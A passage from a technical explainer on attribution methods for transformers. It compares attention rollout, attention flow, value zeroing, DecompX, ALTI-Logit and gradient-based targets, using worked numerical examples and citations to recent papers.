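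Ferrando and colleagues note in their primer on language models that researchers seldom use attention flow because of this cost.

### What rollout assumes

Rollout would be exact if each layer replaced every representation with a weighted average of representations from the layer below. But a transformer's value matrices also transform the representations that attention combines, and can reverse their sign, so later layers can remove what earlier ones added.

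Suppose token 1 attends only to token 2 in both of two layers, and token 2 attends only to itself. In layer 1, the values are copies of the representations, so token 1 becomes x1 + x2 and token 2 becomes 2·x2. In layer 2, the values are the representations multiplied by −1/2, so token 1 receives −x2 and returns to x1, which contains nothing from token 2. But rollout uses the matrix A = [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 1]] for both layers and gives token 2 a score of 0.75.

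Better scores for the individual layers do not solve this. If x1 and x2 are perpendicular and equally long, norms and value zeroing also give token 2 a positive score in each layer, and multiplying positive scores cannot produce a cancellation. x2 and −x2 can cancel only if a method keeps the vectors themselves until the end, as DecompX and some other recent methods do. Rollout scores therefore indicate where information could have travelled more than what arrived.

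The equal weighting of attention and the residual connection is another assumption. Abnar and Zuidema derive the identity matrix from the addition x + W·x, which doesn't take the value matrices into account. In a real layer, the update may be much shorter or longer than the representation it joins. The share given to the residual connection has a large effect on the worked example:

| Share given to the residual connection | Scores for the first token |
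|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.4) |
| 0.5 | (0.725, 0.275) |
| 0.9 | (0.933, 0.067) |

Norms and ALTI avoid this assumption because they measure the residual connection's contribution together with the rest of T_i(x_i). When Kobayashi and colleagues did this for BERT, they found that the residual connection and normalisation largely cancelled the mixing, so each layer mostly preserved its tokens' representations. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* argues that a preserved representation is already a mixture from the layers below. This is a good reason not to interpret one layer in isolation, but composing the layers accounts for the earlier mixing. Value zeroing leaves the residual connection intact, so it doesn't measure how much of a token's content came through that connection.

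Most of these methods also ignore the feedforward step, which processes each token separately but can erase what attention has just brought in. For example, if attention writes a positive number w into an empty dimension, a feedforward step that adds −ReLU(w) sets the dimension back to zero. Attention weights, norms and ALTI would still credit the token that supplied w, but value zeroing would not, because it compares representations after the feedforward step. GlobEnc, which combines norms with rollout, includes the normalisation that follows the feedforward step but omits the step itself.

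Averaging over heads discards further information, since a head with large weights may produce a very small update. Tracing one head at a time also has a drawback, because each head can use the results of every head in the layer below, so head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) points this out but reports that single-head flows were still informative in practice.

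Scores for models that generate text need a further correction. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so early tokens have more routes to the final representation. In a model with three tokens and two layers, where each token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to, the last token gets rollout scores of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 for the three inputs. The last token attends equally to the first two, but the first scores higher because some of its information also reaches the last token through the second.

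Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalising for this effect. For attention flow, Metzger and colleagues divide each token's maximum flow by a factor that depends on its position, so that all tokens score the same when all capacities are equal. This removes the advantage that the attention mask gives early tokens, but it also removes part of a real effect, because early tokens do have more opportunities to influence later ones.

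### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flow has a theoretical advantage over the other methods. They define a game in which the players are tokens from the same layer and the payoff v(S) is the total flow when only the tokens in S may carry any. They reason that tokens in the same layer are not connected to each other, so blocking one reduces the total by exactly that token's flow and leaves the others unchanged. Each token would then add the same amount to every group, so this amount would be its Shapley value and the scores would satisfy the Shapley axioms.

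Metzger and colleagues showed that the key step fails because tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third, which can pass on only 0.5. Whichever of the two comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, as with x1 and x2 for output A.

The same thing happens in the two-layer example. Input token 1 alone allows a flow of 0.95 and input token 2 alone 0.35, but together they allow only 1. The Shapley values of this game are

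- for input token 1: (0.95 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.8
- for input token 2: (0.35 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.2

These differ from the attention flow scores of 0.95 and 0.35.

One could instead calculate a single maximum flow for the whole network and read off each token's share, as the proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky does. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, object that this doesn't define the scores, because a network can have many maximum flows. In the example, the maximum flow is 1, and input token 1 can supply anywhere from 0.65 to 0.95 of it, with input token 2 supplying the rest, so the algorithm's internal details determine the scores. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built the same network in two equivalent ways, with the connections running forward or backward, and the scores differed for every sentence they tried.

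Their solution is to add a penalty, called a log barrier, to the maximum-flow problem:

−μ Σ_e [log(f_e) + log(u_e − f_e)]

Here f_e is the flow through connection e, u_e is its capacity, and μ is a small positive number. The penalty grows without limit as f_e approaches 0 or u_e, so the solution stays strictly between them. The penalty also makes the problem strictly convex, so there is exactly one solution. As μ shrinks, the total flow approaches the true maximum.

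Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, but they define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows in this one solution. Metzger and colleagues had repaired the theorem in a similar way, by defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' separate maximum flows, and they call the resulting link to Shapley values trivial. They are right, because any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of a game in which each group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. This includes raw attention weights and rollout scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that no game could have those as its Shapley values, but their argument relies on a particular payoff, in which the attention on a removed token passes to the other tokens.

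The more important limitation is that the payoff in all these games is flow. In KernelSHAP, the payoff is the model's output when some features are missing, so a null player, which scores zero, is a feature that has no effect on that output. In the flow game, a null player is one that has no effect on the flow through the attention graph. A token can have a large flow even if its value vectors are zero and it has no effect on the model's output.

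When the flow starts from a single final token, the total flow is always 1, because each token's capacities towards the layer below add up to 1. The total therefore can't reflect the model's confidence, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that it does. They acknowledge that it doesn't reflect whether a prediction is correct.

*Generalized Attention Flow* also changes the capacities. One variant uses the average attention weights, as before. The second uses the gradients of the model's output with respect to the attention weights, and the third multiplies these gradients by the weights. Both set negative values to zero before averaging over heads. The scores from these two variants therefore depend on the output being explained, unlike those from attention flow.

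Even with the barrier, the running time grows with the number of tokens, and this kind of problem is hard to solve in parallel. However, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht report that running times in practice are comparable to those of other attribution methods.

### Leaving out layers

Rollout multiplies the matrices of all the layers, but some layers may add more noise than information. Im, Kim and colleagues faced this problem in *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026), where a small device sends parts of a picture to a larger model on a server. The device runs DeiT-Tiny, a 12-layer vision transformer, and uses its attention to choose which of the 196 image patches to send.

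In an example picture of a polecat, the classification token's attention was noisy in the early layers, focused on the animal in the middle layers, and drifted towards parts of the background in the last ones. Layer-selective rollout therefore multiplies only the matrices from layer s to layer e:

R = A_e · A_(e−1) · ... · A_s

Im and colleagues tried different starting layers and measured how accurately the server could classify pictures from the 60, 80 or 100 highest-scoring patches. Layers 7 to 12 worked best for DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Base, and layers 5 to 12 worked best for DeiT-Small, so the range has to be found separately for each model.

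Omitting the early layers means that the scores refer to the representations entering layer 7 rather than strictly to the input. Six layers have already mixed information between these representations, so one must assume that each still mainly represents its own patch, an assumption rollout was meant to make unnecessary.

The choice of layers also depends on a test of how well the patches help the server's model, a different and much larger one, classify the picture. That test suits the transmission system, but it is weak evidence about how information moved through DeiT-Tiny, because a region that DeiT-Tiny ignored could still be useful to the server.

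### Limiting information with noise

The measures so far are weights, lengths or distances, which are "information" only in a loose sense. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in its technical sense and reports scores in bits. Its method, Information Bottleneck Attribution, partly replaces a hidden layer's activations with noise and measures how much of the original signal the model needs. The method doesn't rely on attention, and it was tested on convolutional image classifiers, whose hidden layers keep a rough map of the picture.

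For each activation R in the chosen layer, the method substitutes

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as that activation usually has. At λ = 1 the signal passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise remains. The method measures how far the distribution of Z, given the actual activation, departs from that of pure noise. If r is the activation's distance from its mean in standard deviations, this comes to

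[−ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1)/2] / ln 2 bits

For r = 1, the result is 0 bits at λ = 0, about 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5 and about 3.2 bits at λ = 0.9. The method adds these values over all the channels at each position to get that position's score, then enlarges the map to the size of the picture. In one example, the monkeys' faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received close to zero.

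The method chooses the values of λ by minimising

L = L_CE + β · L_I

Here L_I is the total information that passes, and L_CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the chosen class a high probability. The number β sets how heavily information is penalised. The method starts with almost no noise and takes ten optimisation steps, each with ten noisy copies of the picture, so a heatmap requires about 100 runs of the model. Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network to predict λ directly, which makes each explanation much faster.

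L_I is an upper bound on the true information, so a region with a score of zero passes no information through the bottleneck. If the model still recognises the class, it did not need that region. This conclusion does not follow when β is very high, because the method then discards all the information and the probability of the class falls to zero.

This guarantee covers all the zero-scoring regions together, which occlusion can't offer. If a bottleneck replaced both inputs with noise, output A would no longer reliably equal 1, so the bottleneck would have to let some information through.

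But it could keep x1 and discard x2, or the reverse. Schulz and colleagues note that if a picture contains several objects of the same class, the method may discard some of them. A score of zero therefore does not show that the model ignored a region in the original, noise-free run. The method may also suppress regions that counted against the class, which lowers L_CE. After the optimisation, the model usually gave the chosen class a probability close to 1. Schulz and colleagues also note that the random noise makes heatmaps vary slightly between runs.

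Schulz and colleagues regard bits as an absolute scale for comparing pictures and models. However, the number of bits also depends on β and on the layer that receives the noise, so such comparisons require comparable settings.

The bottleneck differs from rollout mainly in L_CE. Rollout needs only the attention weights from one forward pass and doesn't require a chosen class. The bottleneck also measures information in the forward direction, but L_CE makes it keep whatever helps the model predict the chosen class, so choosing another class can change which regions it keeps.

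## What makes an attribution method target-dependent or target-independent?

Some attribution methods depend on the output being explained and others do not. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) defines this difference formally. The paper introduces PECoRe, a tool that finds which earlier words led a translation model to choose a particular word. PECoRe's targets compare the model's predictions with and without the earlier text, so it needs an attribution method that accepts a target.

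### The definition and its wording

In simplified notation, Sarti and colleagues call a method target-dependent if

A(N, x, s) ≠ A(N, x, s′) for all s ≠ s′

Here N is the network, x is its entire input so far, and s and s′ are the values of two targets for that input, such as the logits of two words.

They count gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, as target-dependent because these differentiate the logit or probability of the predicted class. They also count perturbation methods such as occlusion as target-dependent, because these measure how that probability changes. They describe attention weights, attention rollout and value zeroing as target-insensitive.

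Taken literally, the formula excludes the methods it should cover. Adding 5 to a logit changes the target's value but not its gradient, so a gradient method returns the same scores. Integrated Gradients and occlusion scores don't change either, because they depend only on how the target changes with the input. The gradient norm, which Sarti and colleagues use in their experiments, is also the same for a target and its negative.

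The formula also gives the method a number, but the method needs a function. In the running example, the targets A = min(1, x1 + x2) and B + 1, where B = x1 − x2, both equal 1 at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) for A and (1, −1) for B + 1. A method that received only the number 1 could not distinguish these targets.

A weaker condition fits the examples better. It is a repair of the published formula, not something that Sarti and colleagues propose:

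- A method is target-dependent if there are a network N, an input x, a baseline x′ and two targets t and t′ for which A(N, t, x, x′) ≠ A(N, t′, x, x′).
- It is target-independent if the scores are equal for every network, input, baseline and pair of targets.

A method now counts as target-dependent if at least one pair of targets gets different scores, even if other pairs get the same scores. This condition is easy to satisfy. If we multiplied all rollout scores by the probability of the chosen class, rollout would become target-dependent, although the ranking of the tokens would still be the same for every target. We can therefore use the condition to determine whether a method uses the target at all, but we have to measure how much difference the target makes.

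### One network, two outputs

A one-layer transformer can compute both outputs of the running example. Tokens 1 and 2 have the embeddings (x1, 0) and (0, x2). A classification token starts at (0, 0) and gives each of them an attention weight of 1/2. The value vectors are copies of the embeddings, so the classification token's final representation is h = (x1/2, x2/2). The classifier head, the part that turns this representation into outputs, computes

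A = min(1, 2h1 + 2h2)

B = 2h1 − 2h2

At (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) for A and (1, −1) for B, because it differentiates a different function in each case. Rollout averages the attention weights with the identity matrix, which gives 1/4 to each input and 1/2 to the classification token. This calculation ends at h, before the network computes A or B, so the scores are the same for both.

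A language model about to produce its next word also computes its attention weights before its logits, so the weights are the same whether we ask about "is" or "are". Later attention weights can depend on the word the model chose, but only because that word is then part of the input.

If we swap the head's weights for classes A and B, the network predicts the other class, but rollout's scores stay the same. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges that rollout estimates each patch's contribution to the classification token regardless of which class has the highest logit, but still calls the result "a first-order property of the decision itself". This overstates what rollout measures, because the decision also depends on the head, which rollout ignores.

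### A distinction that cuts across the families

The table shows that perturbation-based methods and methods that trace paths through the network can each be target-dependent or target-independent.

| | Target-dependent | Target-independent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes something and measures the effect | Occlusion | Value zeroing |
| Traces paths through the layers | Relevance propagation | Attention rollout |

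An attribution method is target-dependent if its scores are computed from the output being explained. Occlusion and relevance propagation are target-dependent because occlusion measures the change in an output and relevance propagation starts from a chosen output. Value zeroing and rollout are target-independent, since value zeroing measures the change in a token's hidden representation and rollout uses only attention weights.

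The small transformer gives the following scores at the input (3, 1). At (1, 1), B is 0, so relevance propagation would have nothing to distribute.

| Method | Scores for A | Scores for B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | (3, −1) |
| Relevance propagation (ε-rule, attention weights held constant) | (0, 0) | (3, −1) |
| Value zeroing | (0.68, 0.05) | (0.68, 0.05) |
| Attention rollout | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

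The methods in each column of the first table have little else in common. Value zeroing depends on the size of the inputs and rollout does not, so their scores for x1 and x2 differ even though neither method uses the target. The scores from occlusion and relevance propagation agree here, but they can differ in deeper networks.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, which introduced value zeroing, makes a similar distinction when it describes gradient methods as using "top-down" information from the classification layer. Value zeroing could use such information too, if one set the same value vectors to zero but ran the model to the end and recorded the change in a logit.

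### Weighting attention by the chosen class

Rollout can become target-dependent if something computed from the chosen class enters its matrices. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, do this by replacing the attention weights. For layer l, the two methods use the matrices

Plain rollout: M_l = I + mean_h(W_lh)

Chefer and colleagues: M_l = I + mean_h(max(0, G_lh ⊙ R_lh))

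W_lh contains the attention weights of head h, G_lh the gradients of the chosen class's score with respect to those weights, and R_lh their relevance. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Both methods then multiply the matrices across layers and take the classification token's row. Leaving out rollout's usual factor of 0.5 only rescales its scores.

The relevance R comes from a backward pass that starts with 1 at the chosen class and 0 at every other class. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance wherever the network adds or multiplies two sets of activations, so that the total stays constant. Choosing another class changes both G and R, so it can change every layer's matrix.

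Many later methods use the attention weights in place of R. With that simplification, weighting by the gradient makes the scores for the small transformer at (1, 1) depend on the target. The gradients of B with respect to the two attention weights are 2 and −2. Multiplying each gradient by its attention weight of 1/2 gives 1 and −1, and setting negative values to zero leaves (1, 0). For the target −B, the result is (0, 1).

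The scores now depend on the target, but they no longer show that x2 counts against B. Chefer and colleagues remove negative values on purpose because they object that rollout adds contributions for and against a decision as if they were the same. The method also has the gradient's saturation problem, so both inputs score zero for output A at (1, 1).

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists several related methods for vision transformers. Grad-SAM weights the attention maps by class gradients, Gradient Attention Rollout uses gradients when aggregating across layers, and GMAR combines gradient weighting with rollout over multiple heads. The gradient-based variants of *Generalized Attention Flow* apply the same idea to maximum flow.

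Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, offer one method in both forms. The class-agnostic form, RFEM, runs rollout separately for each head. It keeps only the entries that lie at least K standard deviations above that head's mean and combines the heads into one map. The class-specific form, RFEM-Class, changes a single step, replacing W + I with

(W ⊙ G) + I

The later steps are the same, so comparing the two maps isolates the effect of the gradients. Unlike Chefer and colleagues, Ayyar and colleagues do not set negative entries to zero before multiplying the layers. Two negative entries along a path therefore multiply to give a positive contribution, which is hard to interpret as evidence for the class.

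### Steering rollout with a class heatmap

Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, keep the attention weights and steer them with a separate heatmap. They compute a Grad-CAM map for the chosen class and rescale it so that the lowest patch has the value 0 and the highest has 1. The classification token always gets 1. If d_i is the value for token i, they replace each entry of the rollout matrix with

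M_ij · d_i · d_j

and divide each row by its sum. If all the values were equal, the result would be ordinary rollout.

Jo and colleagues explain that multiplying by both values favours connections between two tokens that are both relevant to the class. But d_i appears in every entry of row i, so dividing by the row's sum removes it again, unless it is zero. What remains is

M_ij · d_j / Σ_k M_ik · d_k

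So only the value of the token that supplies the information makes a difference. The patch with the lowest Grad-CAM value also gets a final score of zero, however much attention it received, because its column is zero in every layer.

Jo and colleagues also measured how much each method's scores change with the class. For each of 800 ImageNet images, they compared the map for the predicted class with the map for the highest-scoring other class, using a measure based on the rank correlation ρ between the two maps. Their printed formula, 1 − ρ/2, cannot give a value below 0.5, so the reported figures presumably follow (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0 when the rankings are identical and 1 when they are reversed.

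| Method | Class sensitivity, ViT-B, balanced sample |
|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.000 |
| GMAR | 0.000 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.027 |
| Jo and colleagues | 0.259 |

Rollout's zero follows from its definition. GMAR's value is only rounded to zero, but it is more informative because GMAR uses gradients. GMAR computes one weight per attention head, so changing the class can only change how the heads are weighted. If one head gives two patches the scores 0.8 and 0.2 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, every weighted average ranks the first patch higher. GMAR satisfies the repaired definition but still gives almost the same ranking for both classes.

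Chefer and colleagues had similarly complained that Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and other gradient methods for images return similar maps for different classes in practice, and they presented their own method as class-specific by design. If the assumed formula is right, the value of 0.027 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.95, so their method did not separate these pairs of classes very well either. This is a hard test, though, because the highest-scoring alternative may look much like the predicted object.

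High sensitivity also does not prove that an explanation is good. Scores drawn at random for each class would reach about 0.5 on this measure, well above every method in the table.

### Projecting contributions onto an output

The methods so far depend on the class through gradients. Another approach starts from the vectors that tokens contribute to a representation and measures how much each vector adds to a particular logit.

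A language model computes the logit of word w as the dot product of the final representation and a vector u_w specific to that word. The dot product is linear, so if the representation is a sum of contributions from different tokens, the logit is too. In the previous section's example, three tokens supplied vectors that added up to (2, 2). Suppose u_cat = (1, 0) and u_dog = (0, 1).

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
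|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector supplied | (3, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Norm | 3.16 | 1 | 1 | |
| Contribution to "cat" | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Contribution to "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Projection separates tokens 2 and 3, which have the same norm. Token 2 lowers the "cat" logit and has no effect on the "dog" logit, while token 3 raises only the "dog" logit.

ALTI, which measures contributions by distance, leaves out this step. Ferrando and colleagues (2022) listed among its limitations that it cannot explain each output class separately because it does not consider the classifier. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) added the missing projection and called the result ALTI-Logit.

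ALTI-Logit works on every layer, because each layer adds its updates to the representation at the last position. The steps are:

1. In each layer, find the vector that each token's representation adds to the last position through attention.
2. Take the dot product of that vector with u_w, which gives a contribution to the logit of w.
3. Divide this contribution among the input tokens, using ALTI and rollout to estimate how much of each input token the representation contains.
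4. Add up each input token's contributions over all the layers.

In the paper's example, two representations contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, so its score is 10 · 1/2 + 4 · 1/4 = 6.

The chosen word is used only in step 2. The shares in step 3 are the same for every word, which is a weakness. If "upon" supplies half of a representation, it gets half of that representation's contribution to "time", even if the part from "upon" points in a direction that has no effect on "time". The method as a whole is target-dependent, but it still relies on rollout's assumption that information stays in fixed proportions.

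A simpler variant, which Ferrando and colleagues call Logit, omits step 3 and assumes each representation still stands for its own token. The two variants gave similar results on most of the grammatical tests, but ALTI-Logit did better when the word that determined the grammar was far from the prediction. This may mean that tracing the mixing matters more over long distances.

ALTI-Logit's token scores also do not add up to the logit. Arras and colleagues point out that the method assigns part of the logit to the feedforward steps and does not trace that part back to the input. They extended the method to Llama models but not to BERT. BERT normalises its representations after each step instead of before it, so extending the method to it would have required a substantial redesign.

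### Carrying the vectors through the classifier

DecompX avoids the fixed shares by keeping the vectors separate all the way to the output. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, write every token's representation as a sum with one vector for each input token:

x_i = Σ_k x_(i←k)

Each layer then transforms the separate vectors instead of reducing them to scores, so opposite contributions can cancel.

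Linear steps are easy to apply to each vector separately, but activation functions are not. DecompX therefore replaces each activation function g with a line through zero of slope g(z)/z, where z is the function's input during the run. This slope ensures that the separate vectors still add up to the true result. The ε-rule of relevance propagation uses the same factor.

A bias doesn't belong to any input token, so Modarressi and colleagues divide it among the tokens in proportion to the absolute value of the dot product between the bias and each token's vector. They tried other rules and describe this one as justifiable rather than uniquely correct.

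Finally, the classification token's vectors pass through the classifier head. This gives a score y_(c←k) for each class c and input token k, and the scores for a class add up to its logit:

y_c = Σ_k y_(c←k)

The DecompX paper includes an example from MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model predicted that the sentence followed. GlobEnc and ALTI, which both stop before the classifier, gave weight to the words "or bolted". In DecompX's scores, these words mattered for the "contradiction" label but not for the predicted one. The example doesn't prove that DecompX's scores are right, because the comparison relies on them, but it illustrates how one set of scores can mix evidence about different classes.

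DecompX and ALTI-Logit, like CP-LRP, treat the attention weights as constants, so a token gets no credit for making the model attend to another token.

Most of the computation in DecompX and ALTI-Logit does not depend on the target, which is their advantage over gradient weighting. Once DecompX has carried the vectors to the classifier head, it can score every class. ALTI-Logit needs only new dot products to explain another word. Gradient-based methods need another backward pass for each class.

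### Removing the target

A target-dependent method can also be made target-independent. To test how much the classifier head matters, Modarressi and colleagues replaced the class scores with the norm of each token's final vector, ‖x_(CLS←k)‖. They note that changing the head does not affect these norm-based scores.

Occlusion also becomes target-independent if we measure how far a hidden representation moves when an input is removed. In the small transformer at (3, 1), removing x1 changes h from (1.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5), a distance of 1.5. Removing x2 moves it by 0.5. These scores measure how much each input affects h, including any part of h that doesn't affect the outputs.

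A researcher may prefer target-independent scores when studying the representation itself. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, compared image encoders first trained either to classify birds or to write captions about them. They used both plain rollout and gradient-weighted rollout to separate the encoders' general spatial focus from the evidence for a class. They argue that class-agnostic maps remain informative for this dataset because each picture contains only one labelled object. This argument would not apply to a picture of a dog and a cat, where a single map cannot show which animal supports which label.

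Another way to avoid choosing a target is to score the features for every output and combine the results. For the running example at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives x1 scores of 1/2 for A and 1 for B, and x2 scores of 1/2 for A and −1 for B. The norm of each pair is about 1.12, so the combined scores are equal and no longer show that the two inputs' scores for B have opposite signs.

This combined score no longer favours one output, but it still depends on the classifier head. Doubling B would raise it to about 2.06 for both inputs, whereas a score based on h would not change.

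### Outputs without a named class

Some targets use the output without singling out any class or word. A common example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_w P(w) · log(P(w) / Q(w))

The sum covers the whole vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Ferrando and colleagues' 2024 primer lists it, along with the difference between two logits or probabilities, as a popular way to measure the effect of replacing an activation inside a network.

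PECoRe can use the divergence between P and Q as a target for input attribution. P is then the model's next-word distribution with the preceding text, and Q is its distribution without that text. The gradient norm of the divergence scores each earlier word for its part in the shift from Q to P. If the preceding text doesn't change the distribution, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every word scores zero.

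In one English passage translated into French, a mob of market women forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. In the next sentence, "they" travel in a carriage. The model translated "they" as the feminine "elles", although French uses the masculine "ils" for a mixed group. PECoRe linked the error to the phrase about the market women.

Under the repaired definition, the gradient norm is still target-dependent here, because the divergence is one of the targets it can take. A tool that always used the divergence, or always explained the most probable class, would offer no choice of target and would return a single set of scores per input, as rollout does. Unlike rollout's scores, though, that tool's scores can change when someone changes only the classifier head.

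A divergence also leaves out the direction of the effect. Suppose A and B are the logits of two classes. At the input (1, 1), the model gives class A a probability of 0.73. Removing x1 raises this to 0.88, and removing x2 lowers it to 0.50. The divergences between the original distribution and the new ones are 0.08 and 0.11. Both are positive, although x1 lowered the probability of class A and x2 raised it.

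## Which output should be explained?

A target-dependent method needs a target before it can compute scores, and a feature's score can be positive for one target and negative for another even when both targets describe the same prediction. Suppose the outputs of the running example, A = min(1, x1 + x2) and B = x1 − x2, are the logits of two classes. The model gives class A a probability of 0.73 at the input (1, 1) and 0.5 at the baseline (0, 0). The table shows Integrated Gradients scores for four targets that someone could use to explain why the model chose class A.

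| Target | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Log-probability of A | −0.13 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Probability of A | −0.10 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | −0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

When the target is the logit of A, x1 has a positive score because it raised that logit. But x1 raised the logit of B by more, which made class A less likely, so its score is negative for the other three targets. All four rows are correct for their own targets.

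### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the softmax changes the gradient. For a class c with logit z_c and probability p_c, the slopes with respect to an input x_i are

Logit: ∂z_c/∂x_i

Log-probability: ∂z_c/∂x_i − Σ_k p_k ∂z_k/∂x_i

Probability: p_c · (∂z_c/∂x_i − Σ_k p_k ∂z_k/∂x_i)

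The sum is the average slope of all the logits, weighted by the class probabilities. If increasing an input raises every logit equally, the probability's slope with respect to that input is therefore zero, however large the logit's slope is.

When the model is confident, p_c is close to 1 and the weighted average is almost the same as the slope of z_c, so their difference is close to zero. With two classes, the slope of the probability is p_c(1 − p_c) times the slope of the logit difference. This factor is 0.25 when p_c is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p_c is 0.999. The log-probability has the same problem, because its factor is 1 − p_c, which is also about 0.001 when p_c is 0.999. Integrated Gradients is less affected because its path usually includes points where p_c is not close to 0 or 1.

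At any single input, the gradients of the probability p_c and the log-probability differ only by the factor p_c, so they rank the features identically. A method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline can rank the features differently for the two targets, because p_c changes along the path. This fits an example from Lerma and Lucas, in which the two targets gave almost the same Grad-CAM heatmap but visibly different heatmaps for a path-based variant.

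*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured how the choice of target affects attribution scores for the language model OLMoE-1B-7B. The model answered 120 questions from the public dataset Natural Questions, and Integrated Gradients scored the prompt tokens for each answer token. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.57 between logit and log-probability scores, 0.62 between logit and probability scores, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability scores.

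### Changing the logits without changing the predictions

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and this still holds if the constant is different for each input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function g(x) to every logit:

z′_c(x) = z_c(x) + g(x) for every class c

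Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged at every input x, but it adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient. Since g can be any differentiable function, it can give any single logit almost any gradient without changing the predictions.

In the running example, let g(x) = 3·x1. The Integrated Gradients scores for the logit of A change from (0.5, 0.5) to (3.5, 0.5), so x1 now seems seven times as important as x2. The scores for the other three targets in the table stay the same.

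*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a large image classifier. After the alteration, Grad-CAM heatmaps for the logits were badly distorted, while those for the probabilities had not changed. Such a difference can also arise without deliberate tampering. Training adjusts the network only through its probabilities, so, as Lerma and Lucas point out, two training runs could produce models with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients.

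This makes it puzzling that logit gradients usually highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. To test this, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with an extra objective that brought this implicit model closer to the real images. The gradients became clearer and more informative, and moving the implicit model away from the real images made them worse. The extra objective also reduced accuracy from 78% to 72%. If they are right, a convincing logit heatmap may partly show what is typical of a class rather than what the classifier uses to tell it from other classes.

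The argument against logits is strongest for someone who uses only the model's probabilities or its chosen class. For that person, the original and altered networks are the same model, so giving them different scores violates implementation invariance. For someone who treats the logits as the output, the networks are different functions and can legitimately have different scores. Using probabilities doesn't guarantee stable gradients either. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two models can have nearly the same loss, which is calculated from the probabilities, and still have very different loss gradients.

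Practical recommendations conflict. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, and recommend them for methods that add up gradients along a path. They suggest logits for methods such as Grad-CAM that use the gradient at a single input, because the probability's gradient may vanish there. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the reverse: methods related to Grad-CAM tended to do better with probabilities, and path methods with logits. The theory shows what can go wrong with each target, but not which will perform better on a given test.

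*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a relationship between the two kinds of heatmap. If H_k is the Grad-CAM heatmap for the logit of class k, before the method removes negative values, the heatmap for the probability of class c is

p_c · Σ_(k≠c) p_k (H_c − H_k)

The heatmap for one class's logit may highlight regions that belong to another class. Explaining the class's probability instead compares it with every other class and subtracts their scores, giving the most weight to the most likely classes, which removes those regions. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, each set of scores combines tens of thousands of comparisons.

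### Why this word and not another?

A contrastive target compares the model's output with a single alternative, called the foil. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, define it as

f(x) = q(y_t | x) − q(y_f | x)

Here q is the model's output for a token, such as its logit, y_t is the predicted token, and y_f is the foil. The paper combines this target with the gradient norm, gradient times input, and occlusion, which it calls erasure.

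If q is the logit, the difference has the advantage that any function added to both logits cancels. The difference also equals log(p_t / p_f), the log of the ratio of the predicted token's probability to the foil's, and its gradient doesn't shrink merely because the model is confident.

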